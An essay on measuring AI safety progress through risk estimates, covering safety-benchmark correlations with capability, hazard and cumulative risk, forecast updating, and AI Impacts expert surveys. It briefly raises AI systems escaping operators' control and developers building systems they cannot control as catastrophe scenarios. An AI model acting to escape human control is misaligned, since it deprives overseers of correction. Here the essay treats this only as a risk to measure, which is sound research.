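# Tracking estimates of catastrophic AI risk as a measure of whether safety keeps pace with capabilities

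## Why judge progress by risk and not by research activity

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Part of it deals with everyday failures, such as biased or false answers, and part with catastrophic risk, the probability of harm on a very large scale. Examples of such harm include a pandemic engineered with an AI system's help and a system escaping its operators' control. Forecasters set different thresholds for "very large", so an estimate means little without its threshold. Existential risk is narrower. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined it as the risk of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In writing about AI, the term usually covers human extinction and the permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity.

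Anyone who funds, regulates or works in AI safety needs to know whether the work is succeeding. Evaluators of public programmes usually separate inputs, outputs and outcomes. In road safety, the inputs are money and staff, the outputs include new speed cameras, and the outcome is the number of road deaths. AI safety has the same inputs, but its outputs are papers, tools and scores on benchmarks, the standard questions or tasks researchers use to compare AI models. The outcome is the level of catastrophic risk. Judging the field by its outcome means tracking estimates of that risk over time to see whether they fall, or at least stay low, as AI systems grow more capable. Few authors argue for this explicitly, so the case for it has to draw on several lines of work, the oldest of which concerns technology in general.

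### Differential technological development

Bostrom's 2002 paper introduced the idea of differential technological development. He argued that bans on technologies with large commercial potential tend to be violated, and that for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order, so he argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear ahead of biological weapons. On this account, an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security, unless a country that others can trust makes it.

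Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research policy in *Differential technology development* (2022), later published in a journal as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). They cite climate policy as a precedent, since low-emission technologies have received preferential support. They describe three kinds of technology that can offset risk-increasing ones. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons would. Defensive technologies, such as faster vaccine production, reduce the danger without changing its source. Substitutes provide similar benefits at less risk. The approach works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and the paper finds that both are sometimes possible.

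It is hard to foresee whether a technology will reduce risk. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) reports that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective, and that each side tends to find its own answer obvious. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would make a first strike more likely, even though such a shield looks defensive. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies worth hastening included superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, partly because it might help contain the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way today. He recommends regular re-evaluation by independent and diverse sources, and says prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help.

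Nielsen's difficulty makes it hard to measure progress by the amount of protective research. If research is protective only when it lowers risk, nobody can identify which research to count without estimating its effect on risk.

### How safety research can fail to make AI safer

In AI, differential progress means that safety advances relative to dangerous capabilities. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a simple model of this in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (alignment is roughly the task of giving AI systems motives that people can trust). Each developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the safety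 range.

Carlsmith names three "security factors" for keeping AI development within a safe range. Safety progress widens that range. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given step in development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step would leave the range. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint).

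In this model, a busy research field might make nobody safer. If researchers publish a thousand more safety papers this year than last, but the papers study problems that matter little or methods that stop working on stronger systems, the safety range stays where it was.

Even if safety papers widen the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely, capabilities may advance faster. Carlsmith worries most about a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If safety research cannot use AI labour to a comparable degree, and developers do not hold back capability development, Carlsmith expects developers to end up quickly with systems they cannot control.

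Developers can also leave good safety methods unused. Carlsmith notes that a developer that can proceed safely can still choose to proceed unsafely. One company's caution also does not make its rivals cautious.

Finally, safety research may itself advance capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety via capabilities", work that raises scores on some safety tests by making models better in general but does not reduce overall risk. One example is scalable oversight, research on how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check. According to the paper, that label increasingly covers feedback techniques that improve a model's mathematics.

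A thousand new safety papers raise the paper count by the same amount, and payroll by about the same amount, whatever effect they have on safety. An estimate of catastrophic risk would reflect that effect, but only if it were accurate. It would show no improvement if the papers were useless or nobody applied them, and it would rise if capabilities had outrun the research or if the research had sped them up. It would also fall when companies or governments held back from a dangerous step, which improves safety without producing any research.

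### Benchmark scores as a substitute

A benchmark score describes the models themselves, so it looks like a better measure than a count of papers. Ren and colleagues tested whether the safety benchmarks in use in 2024 measured anything apart from general ability. They applied principal component analysis to twelve capability benchmarks to find the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most. This combination gave each model a single capabilities score and accounted for about 71% of the variation among their chat models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

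The correlation with general capability was 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could train a bigger model and report the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The correlations were negative, from −81% to −88%, on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where a high score means that the model knows less. The same gain in capability can improve truthfulness and increase the danger of misuse, and Ren and colleagues warn that overall risk does not necessarily fall.

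The models in that study are old now, but newer audits have found more trouble. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than among themselves. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. (The authors do not take weak agreement as proof of bad tests, since a concept like bias may have many sides.)

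*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, but it came last on R-Judge at recognising harmless activity as harmless. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because the score does not distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt. On R-Judge's headline score, a model that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

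Safety does not depend on capability alone. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training specifically for safe behaviour cut vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. But even a sound safety score does not by itself measure risk, which in engineering combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, while only 36 of them distinguished degrees of severity.

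Risk also depends on how often users make harmful requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity, a difference of only 2.7 percentage points. Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by the share of such requests in a collection of real conversations, and estimated about one failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate and toxicity. Neither estimate accounts for how bad a failure would be.

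### Estimating what nobody can observe

The main objection to using risk as a measure of progress is that nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened. Every estimate of it is somebody's judgement, not a count like the number of road deaths. A chart of such estimates over the years may reflect changes in what the estimators read, whom they talk to and what they stand to gain more than changes in the risk itself.

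In 2022, a group of safety researchers suggested measuring progress on alignment with a panel of fifteen recognised experts. The panel would say how confident it was that a proposed solution, if released within five years, would lead advanced AI to increase human flourishing, assuming no malicious human interference. Average confidence would have to exceed 75, 85 or 95%. This average would estimate the outcome directly, but it would rest entirely on fifteen opinions, and averaging would not remove any blind spot the experts shared.

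Such experts supply a subjective probability, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 based on what a person knows. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day, because nobody could yet rule it out and people must decide using the knowledge they have. The example also matters for tracking risk because the probability went to zero when physicists learned more, without any change to the bomb.

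The objection is serious, and some critics conclude that risk estimates are too unreliable to use. But it does not make research activity a better measure of progress. Anyone who welcomes a doubling of safety papers as progress is assuming that the papers lower risk by more than new capabilities raise it, which is itself a risk estimate without a stated number. Counts of money, staff and papers are quick to produce and fairly exact, and funders need them to know whether a grant paid for anything, but they cannot establish whether the world became safer.

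A risk metric can be no more accurate than the risk evaluation behind it. In Carlsmith's cave analogy, explorers with a stronger flashlight may see slime that was there all along and raise their estimate of the danger. The safety range also depends on such estimates. Carlsmith grants that safety comes in degrees and that the model needs a fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure. Developers who cannot estimate that probability do not know where their safety range ends or when to stop.

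Forecasters can test their opinions with a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast of rain gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

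Over many forecasts, the Brier score measures both calibration (it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast) and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. We have no comparable series of forecasts and outcomes for catastrophes. After a year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who put the risk at 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 10% scores 0.01, but that single result is very weak evidence about which of them judged better.

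A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Outsiders can challenge a particular step in the argument, which they can't do with a bare percentage. Carlsmith thinks that a private company whose work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those in nuclear power or commercial aviation, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the work meets clear standards. Carlsmith calls this "vastly more than AI companies currently need to do". Reviewers can grade the strength of a safety case, but deriving a probability from it still requires someone's judgement.

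## What a change in a risk estimate means

Forecasters state catastrophic risk in several ways, and the same news can raise one estimate and lower another. Cumulative risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens before a fixed date, such as 2100. The hazard rate is the probability of a catastrophe in the next year, given that none has happened yet. A conditional estimate is the probability of a catastrophe under some assumption, such as that powerful AI arrives by 2040. Any of these estimates may rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with safety.

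### Yearly risk and total risk

To get through a period of n years, the world has to get through each year in turn. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the yearly hazard rates, then

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

At a constant 1% a year, the risk over 75 years is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%. Over 300 years it is about 95%, so a hazard rate that stays flat is little comfort in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, work in continuous time, where the probability of surviving to a given date is e^(−X) and X is the area under the hazard curve up to that date. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the whole area is finite, which roughly means that the hazard rate must fall towards zero. (They call the area itself "cumulative risk". It is not a probability and can exceed 1. In the 75-year example it is 0.75, against a probability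 of 53%.)

Yearly risk can rise even as total risk falls. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, yearly risk depends only on the current stage of technology, so passing through a dangerous stage faster leaves less time for something to go wrong. Suppose the world faces 20 years at 0.5% a year, then 20 years at 2%, then almost no risk. The cumulative risk is about 40%. If all technology, including protective technology, advanced twice as fast, each stage would last ten years and the cumulative risk would be about 22%. But anyone tracking the yearly risk would see it jump to 2% ten years earlier and probably conclude that the acceleration had made the world more dangerous.

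That result fails if protective measures do not speed up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the area is infinite and the chance is zero. They don't regard this as the typical case, because they expect richer societies to spend more on safety. In the later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

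The distinction also matters for judging what risk reduction is worth. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that people overvalue risk reduction when they focus on cumulative risk instead of risk per period. A programme that reduces risk this decade may not reduce it in later decades.

### The survival effect

Cumulative risk to a fixed date also falls as time passes, even if nothing has become safer. At 1% a year, if the first ten of the original 75 years pass without a catastrophe, the risk over the remaining 65 is 1 − 0.99⁶⁵, or about 48%. That is five percentage points lower than the original estimate.

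Any series of estimates for "before 2100" is open to this effect. A forecaster can avoid it by reporting the hazard rate, or by using a window that moves with the calendar. The risk over "the next 75 years" would still be 53%. (Someone unsure of the true hazard rate should also lower it a little after ten quiet years, though such years reveal very little.)

### Risk per year and risk at a transition

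The survival effect depends on risk building up year by year, as it does for asteroid strikes or nuclear war. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this state risk and contrasts it with step risk (now often called transition risk), a spike of danger during or just after a particular event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as such an event. Afterwards, either the catastrophe has happened or a safe superintelligence can prevent most other catastrophes.

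Quiet years before a transition use up none of its risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the launch of superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise prove fatal. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease continues in the meantime. In his model the risk of a launch falls as safety work advances, while people keep dying at a constant background rate. (He considers only the interests of people alive today. He also grants that there may be no single moment of launch.)

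For humanity as a whole, the drawback of waiting is that other existential risks build up. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a rough guess that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% existential risk, and that each year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. It concludes that delay lowers total risk as long as other dangers add less than about 1% a year. The threshold should be nearer 2%. Waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 51%, so it lowers total risk if the chance of another existential catastrophe during that year is less than 1 in 51.

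The hazard rate is a poor measure of the risk from a transition. It can stay near zero for years as the transition approaches, then jump. It can also rise when total risk has not changed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model in which each new technology is an experiment with its own fixed risk. Running the same experiments sooner raises the yearly risk without changing the total probability of catastrophe.

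AI probably poses both kinds of risk. The risk from misuse of systems already on sale accumulates with every year of use, while the risk of losing control over a much more capable system seems more concentrated in the transition to such systems.

### Timing and conditional risk

For a transition, it helps to split the estimate in two:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe given powerful AI).

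Strictly, one should add the probability of an AI catastrophe without powerful AI, which the examples below take to be zero.

Suppose that over a few years a forecaster's probability of powerful AI by 2040 rises from 40% to 80%, while the probability of catastrophe given such AI falls from 20% to 12%. Total risk by 2040 rises from 8% to 9.6%. Safety at a given level of capability has improved substantially, but the world is in slightly more danger because capabilities are coming sooner. In Carlsmith's terms, the safety range has widened, but the capability frontier has moved faster.

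The fall in conditional risk from 20% to 12% suggests that safety methods are getting better, while the rise from 40% to 80% concerns the speed of capabilities. Whether safety has kept pace depends on the total risk, which rose from 8% to 9.6%, so safety has fallen behind. Conditional risk would have had to fall to 10% to hold the total at 8%.

Conversely, a fall in total risk can look like good news even if powerful AI would be more dangerous than before. If the chance of powerful AI by 2040 dropped from 40% to 20% while the conditional risk rose from 20% to 30%, total risk would fall from 8% to 6%.

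The choice of end date can determine whether total risk rises or falls. If the same forecaster believes throughout that powerful AI is 95% likely by 2060, and the conditional risks are the same as before, total risk by 2060 falls from 19% to 11.4%, while total risk by 2040 rises. Earlier expected arrival adds to the risk by 2040, but the total for 2060 already included most of that risk.

Conditional risk can mislead too, because the range of futures that meet the condition may change. Suppose the forecaster still gives a 40% chance to the kind of AI they first had in mind, with the same 20% risk, but now gives another 40% chance to a milder kind that also counts as powerful and carries a 4% risk. The average conditional risk is 12% and the total is 9.6%, as in the first example, yet no system has become safer. A useful conditional question therefore has to describe the AI system closely,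 including what it can do and how its developers use it. Some forecasting projects already ask questions of this form.

### Progress that forecasters already expect

Today's estimate of a future catastrophe should already include the safety work that the forecaster expects. Suppose next year's evidence can come out in several ways, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and would lead to estimates p₁, p₂ and so on. By the law of total probability, today's estimate must be

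p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

The right-hand side is the average of next year's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is. So a rational forecaster's estimate next year will, on average, equal the present one. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

A safety programme might have a 70% chance of success, with the risk at 6% if it succeeds and 16% if it fails. The estimate today is then 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 16%, or 9%. Success would lower the estimate by only three points, even though the risk would be ten points lower than if the programme had failed. If everyone had been certain of success, the estimate would already have been 6%, and success would not have changed it. For the same reason, a field can make steady progress for a decade without changing the estimate, if that progress was expected.

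The direction of the next change can still be predictable. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith describes a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile downstream, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and their estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see one and it will drop to zero. The average of their possible new estimates, weighted by probability, is still 8%.

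Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views of AI work this way. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is likely, and that a catastrophe is unlikely even if it arrives, may expect to become more worried as it approaches and less worried once it has arrived safely.

The chance that an estimate will ever grow x-fold can't exceed 1/x, so a forecaster whose estimate is 1% should give at most a 10% chance that it ever reaches 10%. Carlsmith worries that people break this rule by becoming alarmed at systems they had fully expected, and reports doing so himself. He had predicted that language models would improve quickly but was still shaken when he used them.

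The martingale property applies to repeated estimates of the same event. For a conditional estimate, the average is taken only over futures in which the condition comes true. The question "How risky would it be to build superintelligence today?" refers to a different event every year, so the answers can fall steadily and predictably. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a guess of 50% for 2022 and also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for AI over the whole century. Much of the gap exists because Ord's figure assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risk. Expected safety work lowers an estimate over time only if the question is about risk under the safeguards in place when the estimate is made.

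### How much an estimate should move

A series of estimates can also swing too much to be rational. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test for this from the martingale property. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in an estimate p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

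When an estimate changes from p to p′, the squared change minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − p′). The forecaster knows p today, and the average of p′ is p, so this difference averages zero.

Suppose we estimate the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. The estimate starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

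A forecaster who starts at 5% has an uncertainty of 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The squared changes in the forecast should therefore add up to no more than 0.0475 on average, however long the series runs. Each ten-point change adds 0.01, so a forecaster who alternates between 5% and 15% each year exceeds 0.0475 after five years.

One such series does not prove that the forecaster is irrational, because the limit applies to an average over many possible histories. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a rational forecaster, the probability that movement reaches 1/δ times the initial uncertainty is at most δ. If a series starts at 5%, movement would have to reach 0.95 to reject rationality with 95% confidence, which would take 95 annual ten-point swings.

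Pooling many series gives a much stronger test. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb requires a total movement of at least 3, the amount expected from about 64 independent series that start at 5% and run until the outcome is known. Estimates of AI catastrophe don't meet these conditions well, because the forecasters all react to the same news and the outcome may not be known for decades. The test also can't show that a single series moved too little, because a rational estimate may only fall slowly each year if the hazard rate is small and constant.

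Careless answers also add movement. Suppose a forecaster's real belief never changes, but each yearly answer contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The expected squared change is then twice the variance of the error, or 0.005 a year. Over ten years, the expected total from noise alone is 0.05, which exceeds 0.0475.

Real forecasters change their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 estimates by 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Random error could explain this only if it were implausibly large, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a belief of 50%. Individual forecasters who showed excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to show it in the second half.

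*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Much of the news that bears on AI risk, such as another model release or open letter, is weak evidence. So estimates of that risk probably swing too much from month to month, and may respond too little when something important happens.

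### Finding out what moved the estimate

If a careful forecaster's estimate falls from 10% to 7%, the change alone doesn't reveal its cause. Researchers may have found a better safeguard than anyone expected, or progress in capabilities may have slowed. New evidence may have shown that the danger was smaller all along, as when physicists worked out that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Or the forecaster may simply have changed their mind.

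Carlsmith soon came to think his published estimate of AI risk was too low after reconsidering his own numbers, although the danger had not grown. His report had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. He had also given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would be developed by then, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if it was built. On reflection, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest when he faced such systems.

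Separate estimates of timing and conditional risk remove part of the ambiguity, but the size of each effect still depends on which change one calculates first. In the first example, total risk rose from 8% to 9.6%. If one starts with timing, the change in timing adds 8 points (40 points at the old conditional risk of 20%) and the change in conditional risk removes 6.4 (8 points at the new 80% chance of powerful AI). If one starts with conditional risk, the change in timing adds 4.8 points and the change in conditional risk removes 3.2. Neither calculation is more correct, so an analyst should show both or take the average.

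Conditional risk can fall because safeguards improve or because forecasters learn more, and a second question can help separate the two causes. Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster put the risk from a specified system at 20% with the safeguards of the time, and in 2026 puts it at 12% with current safeguards. The forecaster should also estimate the system's risk with the 2024 safeguards, given everything known in 2026. If that estimate is 15%, new knowledge or a change of opinion accounts for five percentage points of the fall, and better safeguards account for the other three. Hindsight may distort this extra estimate, but without it nobody can credit the fall to safety research.

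To estimate how much one programme reduced risk, forecasters need to compare the risk with it and without it. The programme described earlier lowered the published estimate by only three points because people already expected it to succeed. Its full estimated effect was ten points, the difference between the conditional estimates of 6% with the programme and 16% without it.

### Which quantities to track

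No single number covers all of these questions.

| Question | Quantity to track | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the world becoming safer overall? | Total risk over a moving window, such as the next 20 years | New evidence, changed opinion, a transition entering the window |
| Are dangerous capabilities coming sooner? | Chance of a specified kind of AI by a fixed date | A looser reading of the specification |
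| Is safety improving at a given level of capability? | Risk if someone built that AI now, with current safeguards | New evidence about how hard the problem is |
| Have better safeguards caused the improvement? | Risk from the same AI with older safeguards, estimated today | Hindsight |
| How dangerous are the systems already in use? | Hazard rate | Wider use of the same systems |

The two most useful estimates for measuring differential progress are the chance that a specified kind of AI arrives by a given date and the risk if it does. Their product is the total risk from that kind of AI by that date. If a forecaster publishes only the total, readers can't recover the two estimates, and they could mistake a rise from 8% to 9.6% for a failure of safety research even if its methods had improved over that period.

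## Surveys of researchers repeated over the years

The longest series of risk estimates from AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how badly it might turn out, roughly the two estimates needed to judge whether safety is keeping pace.

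The series is short. Its questions on human extinction start only in 2022, and the 2024 results apparently remain unpublished, so the latest published answers date from October 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the 2024 results as "coming soon". Manifold, a play-money betting site, hosts the question *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), whose creator was still extending its deadline in March 2026 to wait for them.

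### The sample and the questions

For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the 18,459 whose addresses worked. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a response rate of about 17%, and the 2016 survey had 352 and about 21%. Those two surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML. Adding the other four venues probably did little to distort the comparison, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

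The team shows most questions to only a random fraction of the respondents, and often randomly gives different people different wordings of the same question. A difference between their answers that is too big to be sampling noise must therefore come from the wording.

Every respondent gets one question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

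Each person also gets one of three questions about extinction. The first asks for the probability that "future AI advances" will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the first question.

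| Estimate | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | – | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
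| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

To get the dates in the top row, the team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers about timing, averages the curves, and finds the year when the average reaches 50%.

Wording has a large effect on the answers. In both years, respondents gave higher estimates when asked about extinction from losing control of AI than when asked the general question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. In 2023 the gap between the means was too large to be due to chance. Naming a cause seems to make the catastrophe easier to imagine.

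The effects on timing are even larger. Half of the respondents give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the 50% point was 34 years away by the first method and 17 years away by the second. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions and recommends quoting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

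A related study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found the most extreme framing effect. College graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after they saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny probability, because someone who wanted to give a tiny whole number would enter 0 or 1. She also says that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated the result.

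### Earlier dates, unchanged risk

The 2022 survey closed in August 2022, and the 2023 survey opened fourteen months later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. Every framing used in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift is unlikely to be an artefact of wording. But the median risk estimate stayed at 5%, or at 10% for the question about control.

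These answers don't show that researchers thought safety was keeping pace. The impact question measures conditional risk and the first two extinction questions have no end date, so the answers can stay the same even when researchers expect HLMI sooner. Someone who accepted both the 2022 forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 and the 5% median would have put the risk from HLMI built by 2060 at half of 5%, or 2.5%. The same calculation for 2023 gives more than 2.5%, because the chance of HLMI by 2060 had risen above 50%. This is rough, since it combines an average curve with a median. On these figures, the near-term risk grew because researchers expected HLMI sooner and didn't expect it to be any safer.

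That assumes the 5% reflects a settled belief, and there is some evidence that it does. The median was also 5% in 2016. In 2023, researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and the median was still 5% when the question set a limit of 100 years.

Other answers did change. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68% over the same period, then to 70% in 2023. They also cite a 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, in which the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Either researchers worried less for a few years and then more again, or answers to this kind of question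 vary by a few points for no important reason.

The third possibility is that many respondents answer without much thought. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Someone who thinks the risk is "unlikely, but worth taking seriously" may well choose 5% every year, regardless of what has happened since the last survey. Some other medians have been just as steady. Since 2016, the median respondent has given a 20% chance that technological progress will speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it will within thirty years.

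### What a median of 5% can hide

Respondents favor round numbers, so their answers cluster at 5%, 10% and 20%. As long as the middle respondent is in the cluster at 5%, opinions can shift considerably without changing the median.

On the impact question, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the drop in the share is more than four times its standard error, so it isn't sampling noise. If another 2% or so of respondents had answered 10% or more in 2022, that year's median would have roughly doubled, to about 10%.

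The same effect exaggerates the gap between the extinction questions. In 2023, 47% of respondents asked the general question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% of those asked the question about control. That difference of four percentage points put the median at 5% for the general question and 10% for the question about control.

The fall in the impact question may not have been good news. The mean for extinction or disempowerment rose slightly over the same period, from 15.7% to 16.2%, which is well within sampling noise. If researchers had become less worried about extreme outcomes, both means should have fallen. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the team changed the order and flow of the questions that year. About half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw extinction mentioned, which may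 have led them to put more probability on milder outcomes.

The 2023 answers are also inconsistent with each other. Extinction and permanent disempowerment are surely extremely bad, so the chance of an extremely bad outcome should be at least about as high as the chance of either. Yet the mean estimate was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably lowered their answers for the extremes.

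### How big a change would have to be

Suppose for the moment that answers are spread smoothly. The standard error of a median is then about

1 / (2f√n),

where n is the number of respondents and f is the share of them per percentage point near the median. For the impact question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents answered 5% or more and 38% answered 10% or more. About 20% of them were therefore in the five points between, which makes f about 0.04.

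If f is the same for the general extinction question, the standard error is about 1.03 points for the 149 people who answered it in 2022 and 0.35 points for the 1,321 who answered it in 2023. The standard error of the change is √(1.03² + 0.35²), or about 1.09 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, a change has to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 2.1 points. A median of 5% in 2022 would have had to rise above 7% or fall below 3%. With 1,321 respondents in both years, a change of about one point would have been significant.

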